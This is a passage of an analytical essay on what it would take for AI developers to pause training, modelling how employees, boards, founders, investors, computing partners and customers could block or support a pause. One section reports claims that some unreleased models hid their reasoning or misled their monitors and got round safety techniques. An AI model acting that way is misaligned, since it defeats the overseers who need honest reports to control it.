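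The threat to leave may have been partly a bluff. Wccftech, relaying a report by Business Insider, wrote that most employees did not want to work for Microsoft, where they would have lost valuable perks, and that some had felt pressure to sign. But a threat can work even when the other side thinks it is probably a bluff. Suppose the directors valued keeping Altman out at 10, losing the company at −50, and giving in at 0. If p is the chance of a real exodus, holding out is worth 10(1 − p) − 50p. That is below zero when p is more than one in six, so the directors would give in even at a one-in-five chance of an exodus.

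The episode shows that formal authority over a company can have little effect without the cooperation of its staff. The board had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but it could not make anyone work for its choice. The staff's own influence is harder to judge, because investors and Microsoft were pressing for the same result. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, so Microsoft had its own reasons to make the staff's threat to leave easier to carry out.

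The episode is weaker evidence about pauses than it looks. The board had not announced a pause, and the employees complained about its competence and its treatment of the company. They were also defending a leader many of them trusted. That trust worked against the board in 2023, but it would help a pause announced by a popular chief executive.

The employees also had an unusually good alternative employer in Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. They could have resumed much the same work there. Employees who wanted to escape a pause would need a similar offer from a company that was still training. If all the leading developers had paused together, the offer would have to come from outside that group, perhaps from a developer abroad or a well-funded new company.

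Safety staff probably have less power of this kind. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company soon disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control very powerful AI. Losing those people may have made the company's work less safe, but it went on building more capable models.

### Why pay in shares makes a pause costly

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* discusses the "conditional pause", which a company enters when its models reach a dangerous level. This differs from a conditional pledge, which depends on what rivals do. The essay predicts that if a company paused overnight, senior people would lose their roles, others would have nothing to do, and the backlash might match the one over Altman's firing. A company that expects this will avoid pausing. If it pauses anyway, it may lose its best engineers to companies that haven't.

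A commenter made the point about shares, arguing that companies should pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value if work on more capable models stops. Much of their current pay would lose value in that case. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports that this equalled 46.2 percent of revenue, compared with an average of about 6 percent at 18 technology companies.

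Shares an employee already owns affect the decision to leave differently from shares the employee will receive only by staying. For example, an engineer might own $2 million of stock and be due another $2 million over the next two years. A rival offers the same salary and $1.8 million of its own stock over the same period, so the engineer stays. The company then pauses development alone, and its share price falls by 25 percent. The engineer loses $500,000 on the stock already owned, whether or not they leave. But the stock they would receive by staying is now worth $1.5 million, so the rival's offer is better.

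If the rival had paused too, the company's shares might have fallen by only 5 percent. The stock still to come would be worth $1.9 million, and the engineer would stay. So owning shares gives staff a reason to oppose any pause that lowers the price, but a reason to leave only if another company offers something better. This may be why the essay lists agreements between companies among its remedies. Shares could also make some employees favour a pause, if they think an accident would wipe out the company's value.

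Paying staff in cash instead of stock would remove much of the problem, but OpenAI's stock pay for 2025 came to about $6 billion, nearly half of the year's revenue. A second commenter suggested that companies buy back shares their employees already hold. To protect staff fully, a company would have to do this before anyone expected a pause, since a later buyback at the lower price would lock in their losses. A company could also promise cash bonuses to the people it most needs to keep. A bonus of a little over $300,000 would be enough to keep the engineer in the example, and 500 such bonuses would cost a little over $150 million.

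Share sales reduce this exposure because employees who have sold no longer depend on the price. Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, it was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. It was also considering barring shareholders from selling for longer than usual afterwards, which would have prolonged staff's exposure. Employees who have sold can also afford to resign on principle, whether they think the company is moving too fast or too slowly.

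The essay's other remedies concern work and morale. A company could run an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause and warn staff if one looked likely within a year. It could keep an up-to-date plan for reorganising, offer paid time off, perhaps for several years, and build a culture in which staff admire small personal sacrifices for safety. A commenter proposed giving each employee a "pause role", a research project they would join if the company paused.

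Others disagreed about how hard it would be to switch staff to safety work. One thought that large companies seldom move many people to new work within weeks unless something like the COVID-19 pandemic forces them to. Another replied that software companies reorganise all the time, and that most good researchers already have ideas for safety projects. A third expected the switch to be easy only at a company that already devoted a large share of its people and resources to safety. Someone writing as an Anthropic insider said the company had discussed what it would do if it had to pause.

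The sharpest objection was that a company that pauses gives up its lead and spends its savings keeping talented people idle, while new researchers would soon do the work instead. This is a strong argument against pausing alone for years, but a weaker one against pausing for a few weeks, which is hardly long enough to train a new generation of engineers. Another commenter doubted that staff would have much say, because governments might take over the companies and forbid researchers to work for anyone else.

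### Staff who want their company to hold back

Employees have also tried to stop their companies' projects. In 2018 Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Management resisted, then decided not to renew the contract. Nolan (2026) recounts this in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, along with the principles Google published afterwards, which included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Google removed that pledge in February 2025.

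Staff had less success in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow their AI to be used for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that strike without direct human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting those limits. The number later grew to nearly 900 (Fortune, 2026).

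OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Many of its employees objected, customers protested, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its work on hardware and robotics, resigned. Within days Altman wrote to staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and was amending the contract. Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that the new terms would prohibit intentional surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from commercial sellers, and that intelligence agencies within the Defense Department would need a separate contract modification to use OpenAI's services. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the changes a significant improvement in the surveillance terms, but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons.

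Staff objections probably helped to change the OpenAI agreement, but customers were also switching to Anthropic's assistant that week, and nobody outside the company can tell which group worried Altman more. Before the changes came out, some employees had asked for an independent legal review of the full contract, but the announced terms did not include one.

At Google, staff objections made no visible difference to a deal for classified work. The company signed it in late April, around the time that more than 580 employees urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. The Decoder reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior scientists,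 and drafting a framework for government contracts that Google never evaluated.

In February, however, Google had dropped out of a $100 million contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. A review built into the company's procedures may have had an effect that hundreds of signatures did not. The contest also concerned a specific weapon and was easier to give up than a general agreement with the Pentagon.

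The theory suggests why the Maven tactics failed the second time. In 2018 refusing meant losing one contract. By the time Google signed in April 2026, its managers had seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing, and OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Management now had more to lose from having no agreement, so the staff would have had to threaten something even worse. They were also poorly placed to refuse ratification. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many employees did not know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed one.

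Resignations continued after the signing. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October over its military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. On 12 November, two unions applied to a British government body to trigger a ballot on union recognition. The application covered about 1,000 DeepMind staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The company told WIRED that it had listened to both supporters and opponents and had acted in good faith.

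By 1 December a vote was approaching, and Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent 1,200 staff. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. A union with that right would resemble the ratifiers in Walton and McKersie's book much more than the signatories of an open letter do. It could also help enforce a pause if its members refused training work that their company had promised to stop.

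**Fears about unreleased models.** *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

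Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. There was also debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

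Two dozen sources can't show what most staff think at companies with thousands of employees, especially since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Like the letter on pacing AI development that employees signed in July, the report does show that a group inside each company would welcome some kind of restraint, though the same people might not accept every kind.

A researcher could support withholding a model from the public and still oppose a halt in training, because withholding the model lets them keep their project and use the strongest model at work, while they may lose both in a halt. Staff would therefore probably ratify a longer pause in releases than in training. But a company that stopped releasing models and kept using them for its own research might hardly slow down at all, so the pledge staff accept most readily could also be the least reassuring to rivals.

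### Whether automation weakens the staff veto

People who have tried to organise at Google think their leverage is shrinking. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that technology companies wanted to shift money into AI and thought it might even replace engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher said that falling headcounts had made it harder to mount the kind of resistance that ended Maven. Both claims are plausible, but Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, and layoffs across the industry made staff more cautious. It is therefore unclear how much automation, rather than these other changes, contributed to the failure of the 2026 protest.

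A commenter on the essay about pauses took the argument further. If AI systems can improve their successors, a company can replace talent with computing power, and eventually it may not need human researchers. It could then carry on even after its more scrupulous employees had left.

Other evidence suggests that staff are hard to replace. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 4,000 in 2025, and it probably would not have paid them an average of $1.5 million each in stock if it had found them easy to replace. But that figure is from 2025, and models have become much better at research since then. Steinhorn argues that DeepMind's staff still have leverage, and reports that management has apparently been "timid" about opposing the union. Managers would have less reason to be careful if they thought the staff were dispensable. OpenAI's growth does make organising harder,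 because getting 96 percent of staff to sign a letter in a day is more difficult with 4,000 people than with 770.

Automation could leave the veto with fewer staff before eliminating it. For example, a project might have 200 researchers and need at least 120 of them to continue. AI might then take over half of the work, and the company might later cut its research staff.

| Stage | Researchers employed | Researchers needed | Departures that stop the project |
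|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 200 | 120 | 81 |
| AI does half of the work | 200 | 60 | 141 |
| Company cuts its staff | 80 | 60 | 21 |

At the second stage, the staff have lost much of their power, because 141 people would have to leave together to stop the project. After the cuts, 21 would be enough. A group of 21 is easier to organise, but the company can also more easily pay them off or choose them for their loyalty. If AI eventually did all of the work, staff could not stop the project by leaving.

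Less dependence on staff would remove one obstacle for a chief executive who wants to pause. Engineers who left in protest would take less of the company's ability with them, although their knowledge of its methods could still help a rival. But employees who threatened to resign unless the company kept its promise would also lose power. Cheating might become easier too, because a secret training run that once needed a large team might need only a few people with enough computing power, and fewer people could then leak it.

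## Boards, chief executives, investors and computing partners

Directors can refuse a pledge by giving an order, whereas staff mostly do so by leaving or not doing the work. American company law puts directors in charge of the business, and they normally leave the timing of a training run to the chief executive. Shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers and changes to the charter, but a pause in training does not require their vote. Their main legal power over a pause is to replace the directors who allowed it, so who chooses the directors matters a great deal.

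### Who controls each developer

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who could overrule the chief executive on a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust chooses a majority; the founders control the vote on the rest | The board, though founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The board; for releases, also the foundation's safety committee |
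| Google | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes | Alphabet's board, or the two founders acting together |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | In practice nobody, because Zuckerberg is also chief executive |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk, who holds most of the votes | In practice nobody, for the same reason |

Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement. It has five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before going public, describes the other four. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, holds a class that lets it elect and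 remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share of another class, and that share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees get a class that can vote only on certain matters, and business partners mostly hold shares with no votes.

On paper, the trust's directors could order a pause that the chief executive opposed, or forbid one that the chief executive had promised. But after reading the prospectus line by line, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If the trust and the founders disagreed about a pause, the employees might therefore decide the matter. Anthropic's staff thus have a formal vote, which employees elsewhere lack, in addition to the threat of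 resigning.

An empty seat can also weaken the trust. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in October 2026, before the listing, the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats but had filled only three. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one elected by investors. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break ties, so he would have had the deciding vote if the board had split three to three over a pause.

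The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with only about a third of the seats up for election each year. Shareholders angry at a board for approving a pause will therefore be able to replace it only slowly.

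When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit parent kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the reorganisation go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, but this power is worded to cover releases, so an order to stop training would more likely have to come from the board. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the two were unlikely to disagree often.

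In Putnam's theory, ratifiers mostly block agreements. A trust or foundation set up to protect a mission, as at Anthropic and OpenAI, might instead want more restraint than the chief executive does, and it could replace a chief executive who refused a reasonable deal. OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023 but failed to keep him out, which shows that this legal power can fall short in practice. At Meta and SpaceX, no internal body has even the legal power, because the chief executive controls the shareholder vote.

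### The chief executive's own aims

Putnam suggests three reasons why negotiators with views of their own might take on such demanding and risky work. They may expect a successful deal to make them more popular at home. They may want help with an internal fight, as Italian conservatives did in 1974 and 1977, when they used pressure from the IMF to push through policies that would otherwise have failed. Or they may think the deal is good for the country, which Putnam believes best explains Jimmy Carter's commitment to the Panama Canal Treaty and Woodrow Wilson's to the Versailles Treaty.

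The chief executive of an AI company could have several motives for making a safety pledge. The pledge might impress recruits and officials. It might help a chief executive who wants more safety work win an argument with colleagues who want faster releases. The chief executive might also believe that a slower pace is better for everyone, including people outside the company.

A negotiator's strong beliefs can also prevent a deal, as when Wilson refused the reservations that would have got the Treaty of Versailles through the Senate. He told the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." The treaty needed the approval of both the president and the Senate, so either could block it. Putnam infers that because the negotiators on both sides have such a veto, the range of possible deals may be much narrower than the overlap between the two win-sets.

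Amodei has said roughly which proposals he would veto. In the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He also said the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes both remarks. If he meant them, Anthropic would at present reject a government's proposal for a general halt, no matter how many of its staff and investors supported it, but would be sympathetic to a proposal to go more slowly.

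Existing supporters limit a negotiator too. Putnam's example is a trade deal that helps Silicon Valley and hurts the steel town of Aliquippa. A president with no hope of winning the steelworkers' votes can sign it easily, but one who depends on them may refuse even if the deal would pass. Similarly, a chief executive who recruited people by promising careful development can accept a pause without losing many supporters, but one who promised investors that the company would reach a milestone first would have to find new supporters before accepting one.

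Sometimes the negotiator's own side wants a deal more than the negotiator does. In early 1987, European publics were more willing than their leaders to accept the Soviet proposal to remove two classes of missile from Europe. Putnam says the other side gains considerable leverage if everyone knows the negotiator could lose their job for refusing a popular deal. A government might use this leverage against a hired chief executive whose board and staff wanted a pause. It would have much less effect on Zuckerberg or Musk, whom no board can easily dismiss.

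### Founders who cannot blame their shareholders

Putnam expects negotiators to put domestic politics first when they have to choose, partly because their jobs depend on it. A founder with voting control has much less reason to worry about losing the job, so the founder's personal views should explain more of what the company promises. This is an inference from the theory, not a finding about any particular founder.

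In the earlier example of an invented company, a government wants a pause of at least 6 weeks. An ordinary chief executive needs the approval of all four inside groups, which will accept 6 to 8 weeks if rivals match the pause, but nothing long enough to satisfy the government if they don't. If a founder controls the votes, neither the board nor the investors can block a pledge. Only the staff, who accept up to 16 weeks, and the computing partner, who accepts up to 10, can still refuse. A founder willing to pause for 12 weeks can therefore deliver a pause of 6 to 10 weeks, whether or not rivals join in. This again assumes that only the investors care what rivals do.

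Any chief executive who refuses to go beyond 5 weeks blocks the deal. At the ordinary company, the board would accept up to 20 weeks and could replace a chief executive who refused, but nobody can replace the founder at the founder's company. Voting control therefore makes a pledge easier to keep when the founder wants it and almost impossible to obtain when the founder doesn't. To predict what such a company will agree to, an outsider should probably spend less time on its shareholders and more on the founder's beliefs.

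Control also weakens the founder's bargaining position. The ordinary chief executive can say that investors will never accept a pause of more than 8 weeks, and the government may have to believe it. If the founder says the same thing, the government can answer that the investors have no way to stop a longer pause. It might then hold out for 10 weeks, even if the founder would prefer 6.

Putnam observed that foreign governments prefer to negotiate with a head of government, who can do more to win approval at home. Rival AI developers should prefer to negotiate with founders for the same reason. But when the talks are only about dividing a fixed gain, a country might do better to send "a mere clerk", who can concede nothing without permission.

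A controlling founder can still point to limits that do not depend on votes. Engineers may leave, a data-centre contract may run for years, and a falling share price may make it hard to pay staff in stock. Anthropic's chief executive can also point to the trust, because its directors really could object. These excuses are easier to believe than a claim to be constrained by shareholders, and a rival can check some of them.

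### How investors refuse

The easiest way for an investor to refuse is to sell. This changes who owns the company, much as resignations change who works there. Investors who most dislike a pause sell to people who know about it and buy anyway, so the new owners may tolerate it better than the old ones did. But the selling also lowers the share price, which hurts the company when it needs to raise money. To raise $20 billion at $106 a share, a company has to sell about 189 million shares. At $80 it has to sell 250 million, which leaves every existing owner, including the staff, with a smaller percentage of the company.

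Investors' votes can do little to stop a pause at most of these companies. Anthropic sought extra votes for its founders partly to protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The founders would win a vote on a general matter by 50.1 percent to 49.9 even if every other shareholder opposed them. The other shareholders have no vote on the trust's board seats.

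Shareholders can also sue, but they would probably lose, because American courts seldom second-guess directors who made an informed decision in which they had no personal interest. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders of such a company sue over that balance if together they hold 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $106.45 a share, $2 million buys about 19,000 of Anthropic's shares, so almost any fund could bring a case. But the law protects the directors' decision if they were informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

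The same freedom protects a decision not to pause. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*). An investor would have about as much trouble using the courts to slow the company down as to speed it up.

Investors' strongest threat used to be refusing to supply more money, because young AI companies needed a new round of investment every few months. That threat is now much weaker at Anthropic. The company had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, by Mowshowitz's reading, and had generated $3.9 billion in cash during the first half of 2026. Anthropic (2026) then reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its public listing, for about $93.5 billion, and selling more shares privately at the same time. It expected to keep about $117 billion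 from the two sales after costs, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

Together that is nearly $250 billion, if the company spent little in between. A company with that much cash can get through a six-week pause, or even a six-month one, without investors' permission. But if a smaller developer has $5 billion and spends $250 million a week more than it earns, it will run out of money in 20 weeks, and investors can limit any pause to that length by refusing to fund the next round.

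### What buyers of Anthropic's shares agreed to

Some investors might have stayed away from the offering because of the company's mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors could value the stock less because the company is a public benefit corporation. Anyone who bought in November could have read beforehand about the duty to balance profit with other interests and the trust's power over the board, since both appear on the first page of the prospectus.

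In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

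Mowshowitz was less impressed. He thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so as to sound like a normal company. On delays, he took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also noted that the business plan relied heavily on using AI to improve AI, which Anthropic presented as necessary to keep up with its rivals. A buyer who read the prospectus as he did would not have expected the company to delay a training run by itself a month later.

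Even a clear warning would not have meant that investors approved a pause in advance. Suppose a share is worth $100 if the company never pauses and $90 if it does. Buyers who think the chance of a pause is 20 percent will pay $98. If the company then announces a pause, the price falls to $90. The $2 discount was fair compensation for the risk, but the buyers now stand to lose $8 a share and have good reason to object.

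The warning weakens any claim by shareholders that the company deceived them, because it told them what might happen. They can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones. In the terms of two-level game theory, people who bought the stock accepted an arrangement in which the founders and the trust decide about pauses. They did not ratify any particular pause, and the prospectus did not specify how long one could last or under what conditions.

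### The share price on 30 November 2026

Shareholders had their first chance to react on Monday 30 November, Anthropic's seventh day of trading, when Amodei announced before the market opened that the company would put off training its next model. The shares opened about 7 percent higher (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They were up 12 percent by early afternoon in New York, when Europa Press published *EEUU.- Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa ante el aplazamiento* (2026), and closed up 15.86 percent at $106.45. That was their highest close since the listing, and the day's rise added about $190 billion to the company's market value (정 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*).

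This is at least evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any delay at once. If they had thought the delay would ruin the company's prospects, the shares probably would not have risen so much. It is much weaker evidence that they liked the delay, because many other things could have raised the share price.

The Nasdaq index gained 1.45 percent that day, which leaves more than 14 percentage points of Anthropic's rise unexplained. Other AI shares also beat the index, with Alphabet up 7.4 percent and the memory-chip maker Micron up 6.7 percent. Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic before the listing, according to The State of AI, and a stake of that size would have gained about $27 billion. That is too little to explain a 7.4 percent rise in a company worth trillions, so investors had probably become more optimistic about AI companies in general.

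Over the weekend, rumours also spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, though some experts dismissed them as exaggerated. On Monday, Reuters reported that the company had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in cybersecurity companies jumped, with Cloudflare up 11.9 percent and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1 percent. Such a discovery would suggest that Anthropic's models were more capable than investors had realised, which could raise the share price whatever the company did about training. More than half of the day's rise came after the opening, when the delay was already public. Later news or growing enthusiasm may explain this, but investors can also take hours to react to an announcement.

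The shares were also cheap relative to their short trading history. They had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, during the Nasdaq's worst November since 2008, and 정 attributes part of the rise to bargain hunting. Economists usually measure an announcement's effect by comparing the day's move with how the share normally behaves, but Anthropic had only six earlier trading days for comparison.

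The price also doesn't show what most shareholders thought, because only about 335 million shares, roughly 2.5 percent of the company, changed hands that day. Google, Amazon and the founders may have had quite different views from the people trading, and their views would matter more in a long pause.

Even if the delay did cause the whole rise, we could not tell from the rise how long a pause investors would accept. Under the invented company's formula, two groups of investors can value a 6-week pause equally but have different limits. If the first group has a = 4 and c = 0.5, the pause is worth 4·6 − 0.5·36 = 6. If the second has a = 1.3 and c = 0.05, it is worth 1.3·6 − 0.05·36 = 6 as well. Both groups would bid up the shares by the same amount on hearing of a 6-week pause, but the first would reject anything longer than 8 weeks, while the second would accept up to 26.

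Telling the two apart would require seeing investors' reaction to a longer pause. Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The share price after an extension would be more informative than the price on 30 November, especially if rivals released better models in the meantime.

### Computing contracts

AI developers rent or build computing capacity years before they know exactly how they will use it. They keep paying for it during a pause, so the cost of each week of the pause depends partly on their contracts.

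Outsiders underestimated Anthropic's commitments before it published its accounts. In September 2026, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) counted more than $180 billion of them in the company's own announcements. Mowshowitz used the prospectus to put the total at roughly $800 billion, and expected the company to need more. If Anthropic paid that sum evenly over ten years, a schedule assumed here only for illustration, it would pay about $1.5 billion a week.

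For comparison, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. The company has therefore bought computing power expecting its sales to keep growing quickly. Its cash would cover the assumed payments for about three years even with no sales, so a short pause poses no danger of default, but a long one could if it stopped the growth needed to pay for the later years.

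Anthropic's reported computing contract with SpaceX gives a better idea of the weekly cost of delay. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to The State of AI, or nearly $290 million a week. If half the capacity had been meant for the delayed training run and stood idle, a six-week delay would waste about $870 million.

Anthropic could still use the capacity to answer customers' requests, run safety experiments or train smaller models. When customers want more than the company can supply, delaying training might even increase revenue for a while. The cost of a pause therefore depends on how easily the company can move chips to other work. Google has an advantage because it owns much of its computing capacity and rents some of it to others, so it could rent out what its researchers were not using. A developer that rents a cluster built for one huge training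 run has fewer choices.

The SpaceX contract also comes closest to giving a partner a right to object, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice (PitchBook, 2026). The clause does not mention pauses, but SpaceX could use it for any reason, including disapproval of Anthropic's pledges. Because SpaceX owns xAI, it would also be one of the rivals that Anthropic most wanted to join a shared slowdown. It could refuse to join and then threaten to withdraw the computing capacity that Anthropic needed to catch up afterwards.

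The clause also protects Anthropic. If it gave notice, it would owe about $3.75 billion for the 90 days and could then stop paying. This limits how much money a very long pause would waste under the contract, but notice would save nothing if the pause lasted less than 90 days. By giving notice, Anthropic would also lose the capacity, perhaps to a competitor.

Some of Anthropic's partners can put pressure on it in more than one way. Broadcom supplies it with equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November, according to Zinner. Google is a supplier, a shareholder and a rival. Before the listing, Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion of financing if Anthropic met certain conditions. It then bought about $10 billion of shares, which left $10 billion available. If a condition depended on technical progress or sales, a pause could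 cause Anthropic to miss the target and lose the financing.

According to AllMind, Amazon had $15 billion left to provide under a similar arrangement, which expires 30 months after an event such as a stock-market listing. If November's listing counts as such an event, the money remains available until about May 2029, so a six-week delay would hardly matter. The $25 billion from Google and Amazon together is also about a tenth of the cash that Anthropic already has.

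These partners have little formal power as shareholders because most of their stock carries no votes. Broadcom might have conflicting interests in a pause. As a shareholder, it would share in any long-term benefit from fewer accidents, but as a supplier, it would prefer Anthropic to keep ordering equipment. Its stake of about $1 billion is probably too small to outweigh its interest in sales.

### Customers

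Customers have no say in whether a company pauses, but they can buy from someone else. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI in September as competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers would leave. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year. Customers this large can take months to switch, so a short delay may lose a company very little business.

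The losses accumulate because a customer who leaves in the second week is still gone in the twentieth. Suppose a company earns $1.3 billion a week and each week of a pause drives away another 0.5 percent of that revenue. It loses about $117 million over 6 weeks and about $2.2 billion over 26 weeks. The longer pause is a little over four times as long but loses about 19 times as much. If rivals paused too, customers would have less reason to leave, and the additional share lost each week might fall from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent.

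A pause in training leaves existing models on sale, so it need not break any promise to a customer. Withdrawing a model that customers already use could put the company in breach of contracts and would immediately reduce the $1.3 billion coming in each week. Buyers might also ask for more protection in new contracts if they came to expect interruptions. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that customers might respond that way to its dispute with the Pentagon. If many of them obtained a right to compensation when a model became unavailable, the company's next pause in deployment would cost more than the last.

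## Tying one's own hands to gain leverage or trust

Chief executives inherit many limits, such as long computing contracts and a board that can say no. They can also limit themselves on purpose, which bargaining theorists call tying one's hands. A negotiator might do this to get better terms or to make a promise believable, and the two aims call for different limits.

Suppose a company's board forbids any pause in training longer than five weeks. The company can now promise less, so a rival that wants a deal may have to pause for longer itself. Alternatively, the company might deposit $300 million with a third party, who will give the money to charity if the company restarts training early. Rivals then have more reason to trust the company, because breaking its promise would be expensive.

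### Leverage over the terms

The economist Thomas Schelling made the argument about leverage in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), writing in a passage Putnam quotes that a negotiator's power "often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands". Suppose there are many deals that two sides would both prefer to no deal. If one side makes itself unable to accept any but the few it likes best, and the other side can see this, the other side must choose between those few and nothing, and it will accept one as long as it still gains something. Schelling's example is an American government that negotiates under a law fixing its position. Foreign governments can read the law, so they need not take the negotiators' word for it.

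Putnam also describes how, during the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. He also cites the 1954 talks over Trieste, in which the Italian government said it could lose an election unless it got something. The British negotiator recalled that this card "almost always took a trick". These governments were mostly pointing to limits they already had, whereas tying one's hands means creating a new limit.

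An invented example shows the gain and the danger of tying one's own hands. A government will let two developers, X and Y, train their next models only after they have delayed training by a combined 12 weeks, divided however they like. X's insiders would accept a delay of up to 8 weeks, and Y's up to 9. Because Y can take at most 9 weeks, X must take at least 3, so the possible deals give X between 3 and 8.

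| X's limit | Y's limit | Weeks X could bear | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 3 to 8 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 3 to 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | No deal | – |
| 5 | 6 | No deal | – |

If X binds itself to at most 5 weeks, the range becomes 3 to 5. If the two companies split the difference, X would now take 4 weeks instead of 5.5. But if X binds itself to at most 2 weeks, Y would have to take 10, which Y's insiders would refuse.

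Putnam gives the same warning with a diagram. A side that shrinks its win-set a little gets a better deal, but if that success emboldens it to shrink the win-set further, the two sides may suddenly deadlock. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that were rejected in one capital or the other for domestic reasons. Putnam thinks war became almost inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

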